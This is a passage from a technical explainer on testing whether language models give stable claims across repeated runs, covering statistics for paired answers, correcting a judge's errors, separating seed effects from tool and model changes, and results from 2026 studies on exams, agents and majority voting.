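Ten answers to one prompt make 45 pairs, but they give less information than 45 independent trials. If nine answers say 1911 and one says 1910, the odd answer appears in nine of the pairs, so that one answer raises the estimated disagreement rate from 0 to 20%. All 45 pairs also depend on the same prompt, which may be unusually easy or hard for the model.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, gives as

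design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. With k = 45 pairs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 23. A test with 100 prompts has 4,500 pairs, but they give only as much precision as about 196 independent pairs. Treating all 4,500 as independent would make the error bar almost five times too narrow.

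Miller warns against the same mistake with benchmark scores, where pooling repeated answers to one question violates the assumption of independent draws. Questions that share a passage of text also aren't independent. On the reading benchmark DROP, allowing for shared passages raised his estimate of the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The remedy is to compute one disagreement rate per prompt and base the interval on how much those rates vary. A common method is the *bootstrap*:

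1. From a test with N prompts, draw N prompts at random, allowing repeats.
2. Average their disagreement rates.
3. Do this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the prompts come in groups, such as five questions about Curie, the tester should resample whole groups. Liu (2026) does this in *Faithful Delegates?*, which tests AI agents that negotiate for people. Each negotiating situation appears in seven variants with the same underlying details, so Liu resamples situations and keeps each situation's variants together.

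These methods need a reasonable number of groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping, which tend to be too small with fewer groups. The bootstrap also fails when no pair differs, since every resample then has a rate of zero. The 3/n bound still works, but n must be the number of prompts. If all ten answers agree for each of 60 prompts, the bound is 3/60, or 5%. Using the 2,700 pairs as n would give about 0.1%, which is far too low.

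When the total number of answers is fixed, adding prompts usually helps more than adding answers per prompt. The earlier model is perfectly stable on 98% of questions and, in effect, gives either of two answers with equal probability on the other 2%. With 1,000 answers in total, the standard error of its average disagreement rate is 0.44 percentage points for two answers to each of 500 prompts, and 0.71 for ten answers to each of 100 prompts.

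Two answers per prompt are not enough to identify which prompts are unstable. Two answers to one of the coin-flip questions will agree half the time, but ten answers will all agree only 0.2% of the time. A sensible compromise is to draw two answers to every prompt and then more for the prompts that matter most, such as those about drug doses. If the tester instead draws more answers for prompts whose first answers differed, the estimate for those prompts should use only the new answers. Some of these prompts will have been selected by chance, so including their first answers would exaggerate their instability.

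### Correcting for the comparator's mistakes

A comparator can miss real differences and report false ones. Let s be the share of real differences that it catches and f its *false-alarm rate*, the share of matching pairs that it wrongly marks as different. The observed rate R is then

R = D × s + (1 − D) × f

and solving for D gives

D = (R − f) / (s − f)

Suppose s is 0.9, f is 0.05 and the comparator marks 10% of pairs as different. Then D is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6%. Of the 10 percentage points marked, 5.3 are real differences and 4.7 are false alarms.

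The correction is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and was published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the algebra is the same for pairs of answers. Their analysis also explains why an uncorrected comparator can seem accurate on one model and be misleading on another. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.05, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is 33%. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when it is above. The comparator therefore makes any model near a 5% tolerance look worse than it is.

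To estimate f, the tester needs pairs of answers that make the same claims in different words. A person or another model can paraphrase real answers, and someone should check that no claim has changed. To estimate s, the tester makes one factual change in each of a set of real answers and counts how many changes the comparator detects. The changes should resemble the model's actual errors, such as a wrong year, a missing "not", a changed unit or a dropped warning. Reporting s for each type of change is useful because a comparator could average 90% and still miss most of the dropped warnings.

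*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) bases its account of the estimator's accuracy on the conditions that the calibration pairs are independent of the test pairs and that the denominator, s − f, is not zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction is also unstable when the denominator is small. If s is 0.6 and f is 0.4, the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by five.

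The calibration set is a second source of error, and the interval has to include it. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance, which for the disagreement rate becomes

Var(D̂) ≈ [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − D)² f(1 − f)/n_f + D² s(1 − s)/n_s] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of independent test pairs, n_f the number of paraphrase pairs and n_s the number of planted changes. Suppose a tester has 500 test pairs and 100 of each kind of calibration pair, with the rates from the example above. The corrected rate is 5.9% plus or minus 5.7 points, which is almost useless. About 70% of the variance comes from the uncertainty in f, and less than 1% comes from s. With 1,000 paraphrase pairs, the margin shrinks to 3.5 points. When disagreement is rare, most of the calibration effort should therefore go into paraphrases. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and propose a small pilot set to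 decide how to divide the labels.

The correction can produce impossible results if the calibration set is too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often language models recommend items that aren't in a shop's or film site's catalogue. For one film catalogue, the paper estimated the judge's error rate on missing items from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

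Planted changes may also be easier to catch than natural ones, which would make the estimate of s too high. In the example, if s were really 0.7 instead of 0.9, D would be 7.7% instead of 5.9%. An error in f is more serious. If f were 0.08 instead of 0.05, D would be only 2.4%, and a model that seemed to fail a 5% tolerance would pass.

In a closely related application, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. The judge model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in the calibration set, and then classified 65,704 pairs. To get an interval, the researchers resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's two error rates, so that the interval reflected uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the judge's errors. A stability test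 can do the same with prompts in place of papers. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed constant error rates across all pairs, and that their calibration set contained no pairs written by two humans.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one calibration can in principle be reused for several models if the judge's error rates don't depend on which model it is judging. Those rates may differ if one model writes single sentences and another writes long paragraphs.

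When disagreement is rare, having people check the flagged pairs is often a better use of time than writing more paraphrases. In the example, the comparator flags 50 of the 500 pairs, and about 26 of those are real differences. If people remove the false alarms, the tester only needs to divide the confirmed rate by s. The estimate stays about the same, but the margin falls from 5.7 points to about 2.2, assuming the checkers make no mistakes. The checkers shouldn't see the comparator's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. Mixing in some unflagged pairs keeps the checkers from assuming that every pair contains a difference.

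The model passes if the whole corrected interval is below the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval contains the tolerance, as 2.4% to 9.3% does for a tolerance of 5%, the test was too small to decide.

### Checking that the wording varies

A model that repeats one string on every run has stable claims, but it doesn't meet the other half of the requirement, which is that the wording can vary. The tester can check this with the pairs already drawn, by computing the share of same-claim pairs whose texts differ:

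W = (same-claim pairs with different texts) / (all same-claim pairs)

Two models could both have a disagreement rate of 1% while W is 0% for one and 95% for the other. Only the second keeps its claims stable while varying its wording. W includes only pairs with the same claims, because otherwise a changed date would count as varied wording.

Before comparing the texts, the tester should remove differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, or a model could score well just by moving a comma. The prompts must also allow the wording to vary. There are few ways to write "1911", so asking for one or two full sentences gives a fairer check than asking only for the year. W shows whether the wording varies, but the tester needs a measure of diversity to find out by how much.

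### Ways to pass without stable claims

A low disagreement rate can result from the service or from empty answers rather than stable claims. The table lists the main cases and a countermeasure for each.

| Way to pass | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Cached replies | The service stores its first answer and returns it nine more times. | Time the replies, and repeat some prompts with a unique request number added. |
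| Fixed hidden seed | The software uses seed 42 for every request. | Include control prompts whose answers should vary. |
| Vagueness | "Curie won it in the early twentieth century." | Require an answer at a set precision, such as a year. |
| Constant refusal | "I can't help with that." | Set a minimum share of prompts that the model must answer. |
| Fixed option letter | The model always chooses option A. | Shuffle the options and check whether the model still chooses the same content. |

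*Cached replies.* Providers often cache the intermediate results of processing a prompt, which is harmless here because the model still draws each answer afresh. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for this caching by timing replies to repeated prompts and to new random ones, with 250 timings of each kind. They detected it at 8 of 17 providers in September and October 2024. A fast first word can come from this kind of caching, so it doesn't show that the service stored the reply. A stored reply would repeat the text exactly, and all of it would probably arrive faster than the model could generate it.

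Adding a unique number to each prompt should force the service to produce a new reply instead of returning a stored one. It can also change the answer distribution, so the tester should add the numbers only in a separate control. If the original prompts produce identical texts and the numbered ones don't, the service is probably reusing stored replies.

Zhu and colleagues tested four reasoning models on three benchmarks, repeating every question up to 16 times under each of 16 fixed seeds. For the two smaller models, the benchmark results stopped changing by the second repeat in all 48 combinations of seed and benchmark. The scores still differed considerably between seeds.

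The two larger models' results often kept changing for longer, even though the seed was fixed. Differences in batching or rounding may explain this. Microsoft likewise warns that with its seed setting, some variation is common even when the seed and the reported system configuration match, especially in longer outputs. Small differences between texts therefore don't prove that the seeds were fresh.

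To check whether outputs can vary between runs, the tester can send control prompts that ask for a random three-digit number or the name of any city, using the same settings as the main test. Models produce some answers more often than others, so repeated answers to one prompt prove little. But if several such prompts each get the same reply in all ten runs, the service has probably fixed the seed, stored the replies or turned sampling off.

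Counting refusal as a possible answer doesn't catch a model that refuses every time, so the tester also needs to measure the share of answers that state what the question asks for. A test might require at least 95% of such answers and a disagreement rate below 5%. For the Curie question, any year counts, so the check still needs no answer key. To catch a model that hedges everything with "possibly", the tester can also report the share of answers that commit to one option.

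A model that always chose A on multiple-choice questions would get a perfect consistency rate. Nalbandyan and colleagues test for this kind of bias separately, by moving the correct answer to a different letter. If shuffling the options changes the model's answer, its stability depended on their positions. The change isn't evidence of instability across seeds, because shuffling changes the prompt.

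### Changes that don't come from the seed

Two answers can also differ because something other than the seed changed between the runs. Users see inconsistency either way, but the causes need different fixes, so a good test separates them.

A model that searches the web may find different pages on two runs. The pages may have changed in the meantime, which has nothing to do with the seed. But the model may also have written a different search query because of an early random draw, and that is an effect of the seed. Saving the search results from the first run and reusing them would remove both effects. A tester can separate them with three versions of the test:

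- *Fixed documents*: every run gets the same documents in the prompt, so the seed can affect only how the model reads and reports them.
- *Frozen collection*: the model writes its own queries, but searches a saved copy of the documents.
- *Live tools*: the model uses the real search engine.

If the disagreement rates were 3%, 8% and 12%, the choice of queries would add about 5 percentage points and changes in the live sources another 4. The same approach works for other tools, such as a database or a calendar. When the model takes actions instead of writing an answer, the tester has to compare the outcomes of those actions.

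The prompt can also change without the tester noticing, because many products add the date, the user's location or earlier conversations to it. The tester should hold these constant where possible and otherwise record them.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may change their software and hardware, or the model itself, even behind an address meant to serve one fixed version. A model update during a stability test can make stable answers look unstable. Suppose a model always answers 1911, the provider updates it after the fifth of ten answers, and the new version always answers 1910. Both versions are stable, but 25 of the 45 pairs of answers differ, an apparent disagreement rate of 56%. The tester can identify the cause from the order of the answers, because every differing pair has one answer from before the update and one from after.

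In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their method uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the reply to such a prompt switches between the two tokens from run to run, but even a small change to the model usually makes it return the same one every time. To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each and kept those whose replies differed. They recorded 50 replies to each as a reference, then sent up to five of these prompts, three times each, once a day.

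Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so the rate may not apply to the most expensive models, but it is high enough that a test lasting several weeks should include a check for such changes.

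Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring would cost only about half a dollar per endpoint per year. The method works best at temperature zero, so it is poorly suited to models that accept only the default temperature. It also requires access to the first token the model writes, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can detect a single step of further training, but it needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. *You've Changed* (2025) needs only text. It collects outputs at two different times and tests statistically whether they came from the same model. OpenAI says that the system fingerprint, an identifier it returns with a reply, changes when the company updates its serving configuration, which may happen a few times a year.

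Some faults affect only part of a service. Chauvin and colleagues cite errors in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. During such a fault, one of two identical requests sent at the same moment could reach a healthy server and the other a faulty one. A check before and after the test wouldn't necessarily catch this, and a tester who sees only the outputs can't separate the fault's effect from the seed's.

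To keep model updates out of the comparison, the tester should draw all the answers to each prompt within a short time and run the change check before and after the whole test. An update during the test will split the answers to only one or two prompts. However, such a test misses variation between quiet and busy hours, which real users would see. Comparing the first round of answers with a second round from another day measures that variation separately.

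## How stable current models' answers are

Four studies from 2026 gave models the same questions or tasks several times and reported how often the results changed. One, on multiple-choice exams, recorded which option the models chose. The others mainly measured whether each answer was right or each task succeeded, which is only indirect evidence of whether the models' claims changed.

### Ten answers to each exam question

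Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, tested 18 openly available models on one or both of two multiple-choice exams, asking each question ten times, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The exams were MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and MedQA, with 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. (The paper gives the number of models as 26 because it counts twice the eight that took both exams.) A model counted as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times out of ten.

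At the lowest temperature, models with 2 to 8 billion parameters typically answered 50% to 85% of the questions consistently. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025), a longer preprint of the same study, gives the range as 50% to 80%. Three models with roughly 50 to 70 billion parameters did much better. The table gives the share of MMLU-Redux questions each model answered consistently.

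| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, base | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, instruct | 78% | 57% | 44% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

Consistency depends on training as well as size. A base model has learned only to continue text, while developers have trained an instruct model further to follow instructions. At temperature 1, the instruct version of Llama-3-8B was consistent on more than four times as many questions as the base version, which is the same size.

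Temperature has a large effect on the small models because their most likely answer is often not much more probable than the alternatives. Suppose a model has only two options and gives one of them a probability of 95% at temperature 0.3. At temperature 1, that probability falls to 71%, and the chance of getting that option in at least nine of ten samples falls from 91% to 16%.

A model's overall score can hide this instability. Llama-3-8B's accuracy at temperature 1 had a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points over the ten runs, although it was consistent on just 11% of the questions, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

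The nine-out-of-ten rule is also fairly lenient, because one odd answer in ten means an estimated disagreement rate of 20%. A model that gave its usual answer to a question on only 90% of runs would still pass 74% of the time. The share of questions that meet a 5% tolerance is therefore probably lower than the share in the table, at least for the small models.

The comparison between small and medium-sized models may be unreliable. The study includes only three medium-sized models, and Pinhanez and colleagues note that larger models are more likely to have memorised benchmark questions. At each of the three temperatures, they also report identical MMLU-Redux figures for a 2-billion-parameter Granite model and an 8-billion-parameter one, which looks like a copying error. The answer options also stayed in the same order on every run, so a model that tended to choose one letter would look consistent.

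Most of the runs also cut the model off after three tokens, according to the preprint, so the model had to name an option immediately. The study therefore measures how stable answers are when the model gives them without a long chain of reasoning.

### Medical questions

The researchers used MedQA to compare general models with models trained further on medical text. The best medical model, MedLlama3-v20, was consistent on 96% of the questions at temperature 0.3 and 88% at temperature 1. It is in the small group, but these results are close to those of the medium-sized models on general knowledge. Another medical model, MedAlpaca-7B, was consistent on only 49% and 17% at the same temperatures, so medical training doesn't reliably make answers stable.

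Raising the temperature makes the consistency test stricter, because a model then consistently chooses only the options to which it assigns high probability. On MMLU-Redux, answers that stayed consistent at higher temperatures were more often right. Of the questions that Llama-3-8B answered consistently, it got 81% right at temperature 0.3 and 94% at temperature 1. On MedQA, the accuracy of consistent answers fell for many models as the temperature rose. BioMistral-7B got 34% of its consistent answers right at temperature 0.3 and only 20% at temperature 1, apparently because it assigned high probability to wrong options.

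These figures probably overstate how stable the models' medical advice would be. In an exam, a model only chooses a letter, but when it writes advice it can omit a warning, change a dose or hedge on one run and not on another.

Pinhanez and colleagues also cite *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024), a study of judge models. It repeated each evaluation five times at temperature 1 and found limited consistency. An inconsistent judge would add its own disagreements to a stability test.

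### New seeds and new wordings

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of changing the seed with the effect of rewording the question. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-Mini, Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B) 150 short factual SimpleQA questions, 102 TruthfulQA questions that test for common misconceptions, and 150 GSM8K mathematics problems. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at temperature 0.7.

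Qwen-3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of cases when it answered the same wording of a TruthfulQA question twice, and in 17.2% when it answered two different wordings. Rewording caused significantly more disagreement than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

Answers to different wordings can't, on average, agree more often than repeated answers to the same wording, so the size of this gap is more informative than its direction. If a model answers one wording correctly with probability p and another with probability q, the gap is exactly (p − q)². For Qwen-3 8B it was 10.6 percentage points, so the typical difference between p and q was √0.106, or about 0.33. A model with that difference might, for example, answer a question correctly on 90% of runs with one wording and 57% with another.

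Some of the gap could come from rewordings that accidentally changed the question, but these are unlikely to explain most of it. The researchers had two other models check each rewording, and human annotators agreed with the checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they looked at.

The researchers also repeated questions with greedy decoding, where runs differ only because of rounding and batching. Repeated answers to the same wording of a question differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the setting, while answers to different wordings differed in up to 16.4%.

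If the graders made no mistakes, all these percentages are lower limits on the disagreement rate for claims. A right answer and a wrong one must make different claims, but two wrong answers can also differ from each other. In the one setting where rewording made no significant difference, Llama-3.1 8B got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right, so two of its answers could differ in correctness at most about 2% of the time, even if it gave a new wrong answer on every run.

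Compared with repeating one wording five times, using five different wordings raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five attempts would succeed by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Someone who tests a model by repeating one prompt will therefore overestimate how reliable it is for users who each word the question differently.

Models with the same average success can differ considerably in how consistently they succeed when a task is reworded. The main experiment tested more than twenty models with greedy decoding. GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had almost the same average success on a test of using software tools. GPT-5.4-Mini could do fewer of the tasks but did them more dependably. It was 6.8 points less likely to succeed with at least one of five wordings and 9.6 points more likely to succeed with all five.

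### Agents that repeat a whole task

An *agent* is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, came out in early 2024. The newest were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026.

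The agents made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, which require searching the web, doing calculations and reading files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could and left reasoning models at their default settings.

*Outcome consistency* measures how predictably an agent succeeds or fails at a task. If it succeeds with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives

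C = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has an outcome consistency (C) of 0.6², or 0.36. This sounds worse than it is, because two runs still have the same outcome 68% of the time. C is lower than that because it equals one minus twice the probability that two runs differ. For a success rate p, that probability is 2p(1 − p), which is 32% at p = 0.8.

A related score is the probability that all k runs succeed, which is pᵏ for one task if each run succeeds independently with probability p. At p = 0.8, five runs all succeed with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

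With only five runs, outcome consistency comes out too high on average because the researchers use the observed share of successes in place of the true probability of success, p. An agent with a 1/2 chance of succeeding on each run has a true consistency of 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so it always scores above 0. The probability that all five runs succeed or all five fail is 1/16, and the score is then 1. A split of four to one has a probability of 5/16 and scores 0.36, and a split of three to two has a probability of 5/8 and scores 0.04. The average score is 0.2.

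| Chance of success, p | True outcome consistency | Average score from five runs | All five succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.49 | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 3% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.03% | 67% |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

A reader can remove this bias from a published average over five runs by multiplying it by five, subtracting one and dividing by four. An average of 0.7 becomes 0.625, which means two runs differ in outcome about 19% of the time.

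Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency across all 15 models, and the newest models didn't reliably do better on both benchmarks. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well the agents predict their own failures, improved only slightly. An earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, so it's best to ignore older figures from this study.

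The τ-bench results are also imprecise because they cover only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. The researchers left out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. If an agent goes from five successes to three on one of the 26, its average outcome consistency falls by almost 0.04.

The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. This can be as harmless as a change in wording if every run ends with the same result, although it makes the agent's work harder to audit. The researchers accept that some users may want the order to vary and suggest that those users leave it out of the score.

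### Computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They used OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. In ten attempts at each task, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but every time on only about 36%, so its results varied between attempts on about 42%.

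They also ran three models three times on each task, with GPT-5 at temperature 1 because its provider requires it. The table's last column is calculated from the two success-rate columns. With three runs, the share of pairs of runs that differ in outcome must be between one and two times the gap between those rates.

| Model | Average success | All three runs succeed | Pairs of runs that differ in outcome |
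|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 9–18% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 12–24% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 15–30% |

If GPT-5 had succeeded with the same 57.6% probability on every task, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only 19% of tasks. It actually did so on 45.4%, so its successes were concentrated on tasks it could do fairly dependably.

The researchers tested whether three smaller models became more consistent when their randomness was removed with temperature zero and batch-invariant kernels. The share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Even without this randomness, the average success rate was well above the share of tasks that succeeded every time, so some tasks still succeeded in one run and failed in another. Since the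 models' arithmetic no longer varied, the differences presumably came from the computer they were operating, for example a window that took longer to open.

Cosmetic changes to the desktop also affected some models. When two of the three runs used an altered desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Kimi 2.5's share barely changed.

Vague instructions accounted for part of the inconsistency. An agent may interpret the same instruction differently from one run to the next, and the benchmark may accept only one interpretation. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed on all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The share rose from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. It therefore makes sense to clarify a question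 before attributing different answers to the seed.

### Why size seems to help in one study and not in another

In the exam study, larger models were far more consistent than smaller ones, but Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't contradict each other.

When a larger model can answer a multiple-choice exam question, it gives nearly all the probability to the correct letter. An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and a difference in an early step can change the steps that follow. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve such a task.

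The measure may matter just as much, because an agent that always fails a task gets a perfect outcome consistency score on it. Suppose a small agent always succeeds on 30 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 70. Its outcome consistency is 1. A larger agent always succeeds on the same 30 tasks and has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of the others. Its average success rate is 65% instead of 30%, but its outcome consistency is only 0.3.

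An agent can fail in a different way on every run and still have a perfectly consistent outcome. A small model can't easily get credit for consistent failure on a multiple-choice exam, because it has to choose the same wrong letter at least nine times on a question.

The probability that all runs succeed rises with p, so it tends to be higher for more capable models. In the example, the larger agent would succeed in all five runs on about 32% of the tasks, slightly more than the small agent's 30%. This fits the results for computer-use agents, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both the highest average success rate and the highest share of tasks completed in every run.

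Rabanser and colleagues call a model "small" if its provider designed it for speed and low cost. They also ran the models at different settings. Several of the strongest are reasoning models that ran at their default settings, while other models ran at temperature zero, so some of the larger models' extra variation may come from ordinary sampling.

### Why a stable outcome can hide unstable claims

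A pass/fail score reduces each answer to one bit. The table shows how much this can miss, using a hypothetical grader that checks only the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize (1911).

| One run | Another run | Same outcome? | Same claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 1910 | No | No |
| 1910 | 1912 | Yes, both wrong | No, they contradict each other |
| 1911, for chemistry | 1911, for physics | Yes, both right | No, they contradict each other |
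| 1911 | Probably 1911 | Yes, both right | No, the stated confidence differs |
| She won it in 1911. | It was in 1911 that she won it. | Yes, both right | Yes |

The second row is the most serious problem for hard questions. If a model always picks at random among ten equally likely wrong answers, it is marked wrong every time, but its disagreement rate is 90%. Similarly, an agent that fails to change a customer's flight might do nothing on one run and cancel the booking on another. Both runs would get the same score, even though the difference matters to the customer.

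On easy questions with one short answer, outcomes are a better guide to how stable a model's answers are. GAIA requires a particular short answer, so two successful runs must have given essentially the same one, though their explanations could still contradict each other.

The exam study comes closest to measuring claims, because choosing an option amounts to making one. Its results for the medium-sized models are encouraging, but they apply to multiple-choice questions. They can't show how often a model would change a date or drop a warning in a page of free text. General-knowledge tests such as MMLU-Redux include some questions about law, but none of the four studies reports separate results for them. None of the studies included a model released after May 2026.

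Some of the missing measurements could be made without generating any new text. Faghih and colleagues have published their models' full answers along with the grades, so a tester could run a comparator on those answers and count the changed claims.

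## Stable answers and correct answers

A model that dates Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize to 1910 on every run is stable but wrong. Agreement between runs is often good evidence that an answer is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the model makes its mistakes.

### When agreement is evidence

Semantic entropy and similar error detectors rely on the idea that a model will repeat a learned fact on most runs, but its answers will scatter when it hasn't learned the fact and has to guess, because there are usually many more wrong answers than right ones.

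Suppose a model gives the correct answer on 30% of runs and spreads the other 70% evenly over 20 wrong answers, at 3.5% each. Two independent answers are both correct with probability 0.3², or 0.09. They give the same wrong answer with probability 20 × 0.035², or 0.0245. Two answers that agree are therefore right 79% of the time, compared with 30% for a single answer.

Now suppose the whole 70% goes to one wrong answer. Two sampled responses both give that answer with probability 0.49, and when two responses agree, they are right only 16% of the time.

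The argument therefore fails when a model has learned a misconception, because it will repeat the misconception as consistently as a fact. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes this problem for panels of different models. When a model in the panel is wrong, with probability s it gives the same wrong answer that other mistaken models tend to give, and otherwise it gives a wrong answer of its own. No measure of agreement can detect the error if every model in the panel, or every sample from a single model, gives the same wrong answer.

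### Voting pushes both ways

A common way to use agreement is to draw several answers and return the most common one, a method called *self-consistency* or majority voting. With two options and an odd number n of independent votes, each correct with probability p, the majority is correct with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, over all k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes from n. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) traces this result to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. For five votes and p = 0.6, the chances of three, four and five correct votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683.

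| Accuracy of one answer | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

Voting makes the answer more stable in both rows, whether the majority is usually right or usually wrong. In each row, the disagreement rate falls from 48% for single answers to 43% for five-vote majorities and 26% for 25-vote majorities.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can work even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are spread across many options. It cites PaLM-540B, an older model whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with voting over 40 samples per problem.

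The guide also claims that accuracy always rises with more samples, which is wrong for some questions. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that as samples increase, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Voting accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions where that answer is correct. For example, on a test of 100 two-option questions, a model might have a 60% chance of answering each of 70 questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of the other 30. Its average score is 54% with single answers and approaches 70% with many votes, but its accuracy on the 30 harder questions falls towards zero.

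Such questions can make up most of a hard test. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most problems in a hard science benchmark. Two methods that need little computation to decide which problems to vote on failed to prevent this. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three answers from Google's Gemini scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while a single call scored 78.5. The difference is small, but the researchers found that Gemini often made the same mistake in at least two of the three runs, such as counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

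Reasoning may make wrong answers repeat more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched models' reasoning mode on and off without changing their weights and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. The total harm to voting was smaller than this increase suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the result. Giving more confident answers more weight did not reliably beat an ordinary vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

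### Errors that remain in larger models

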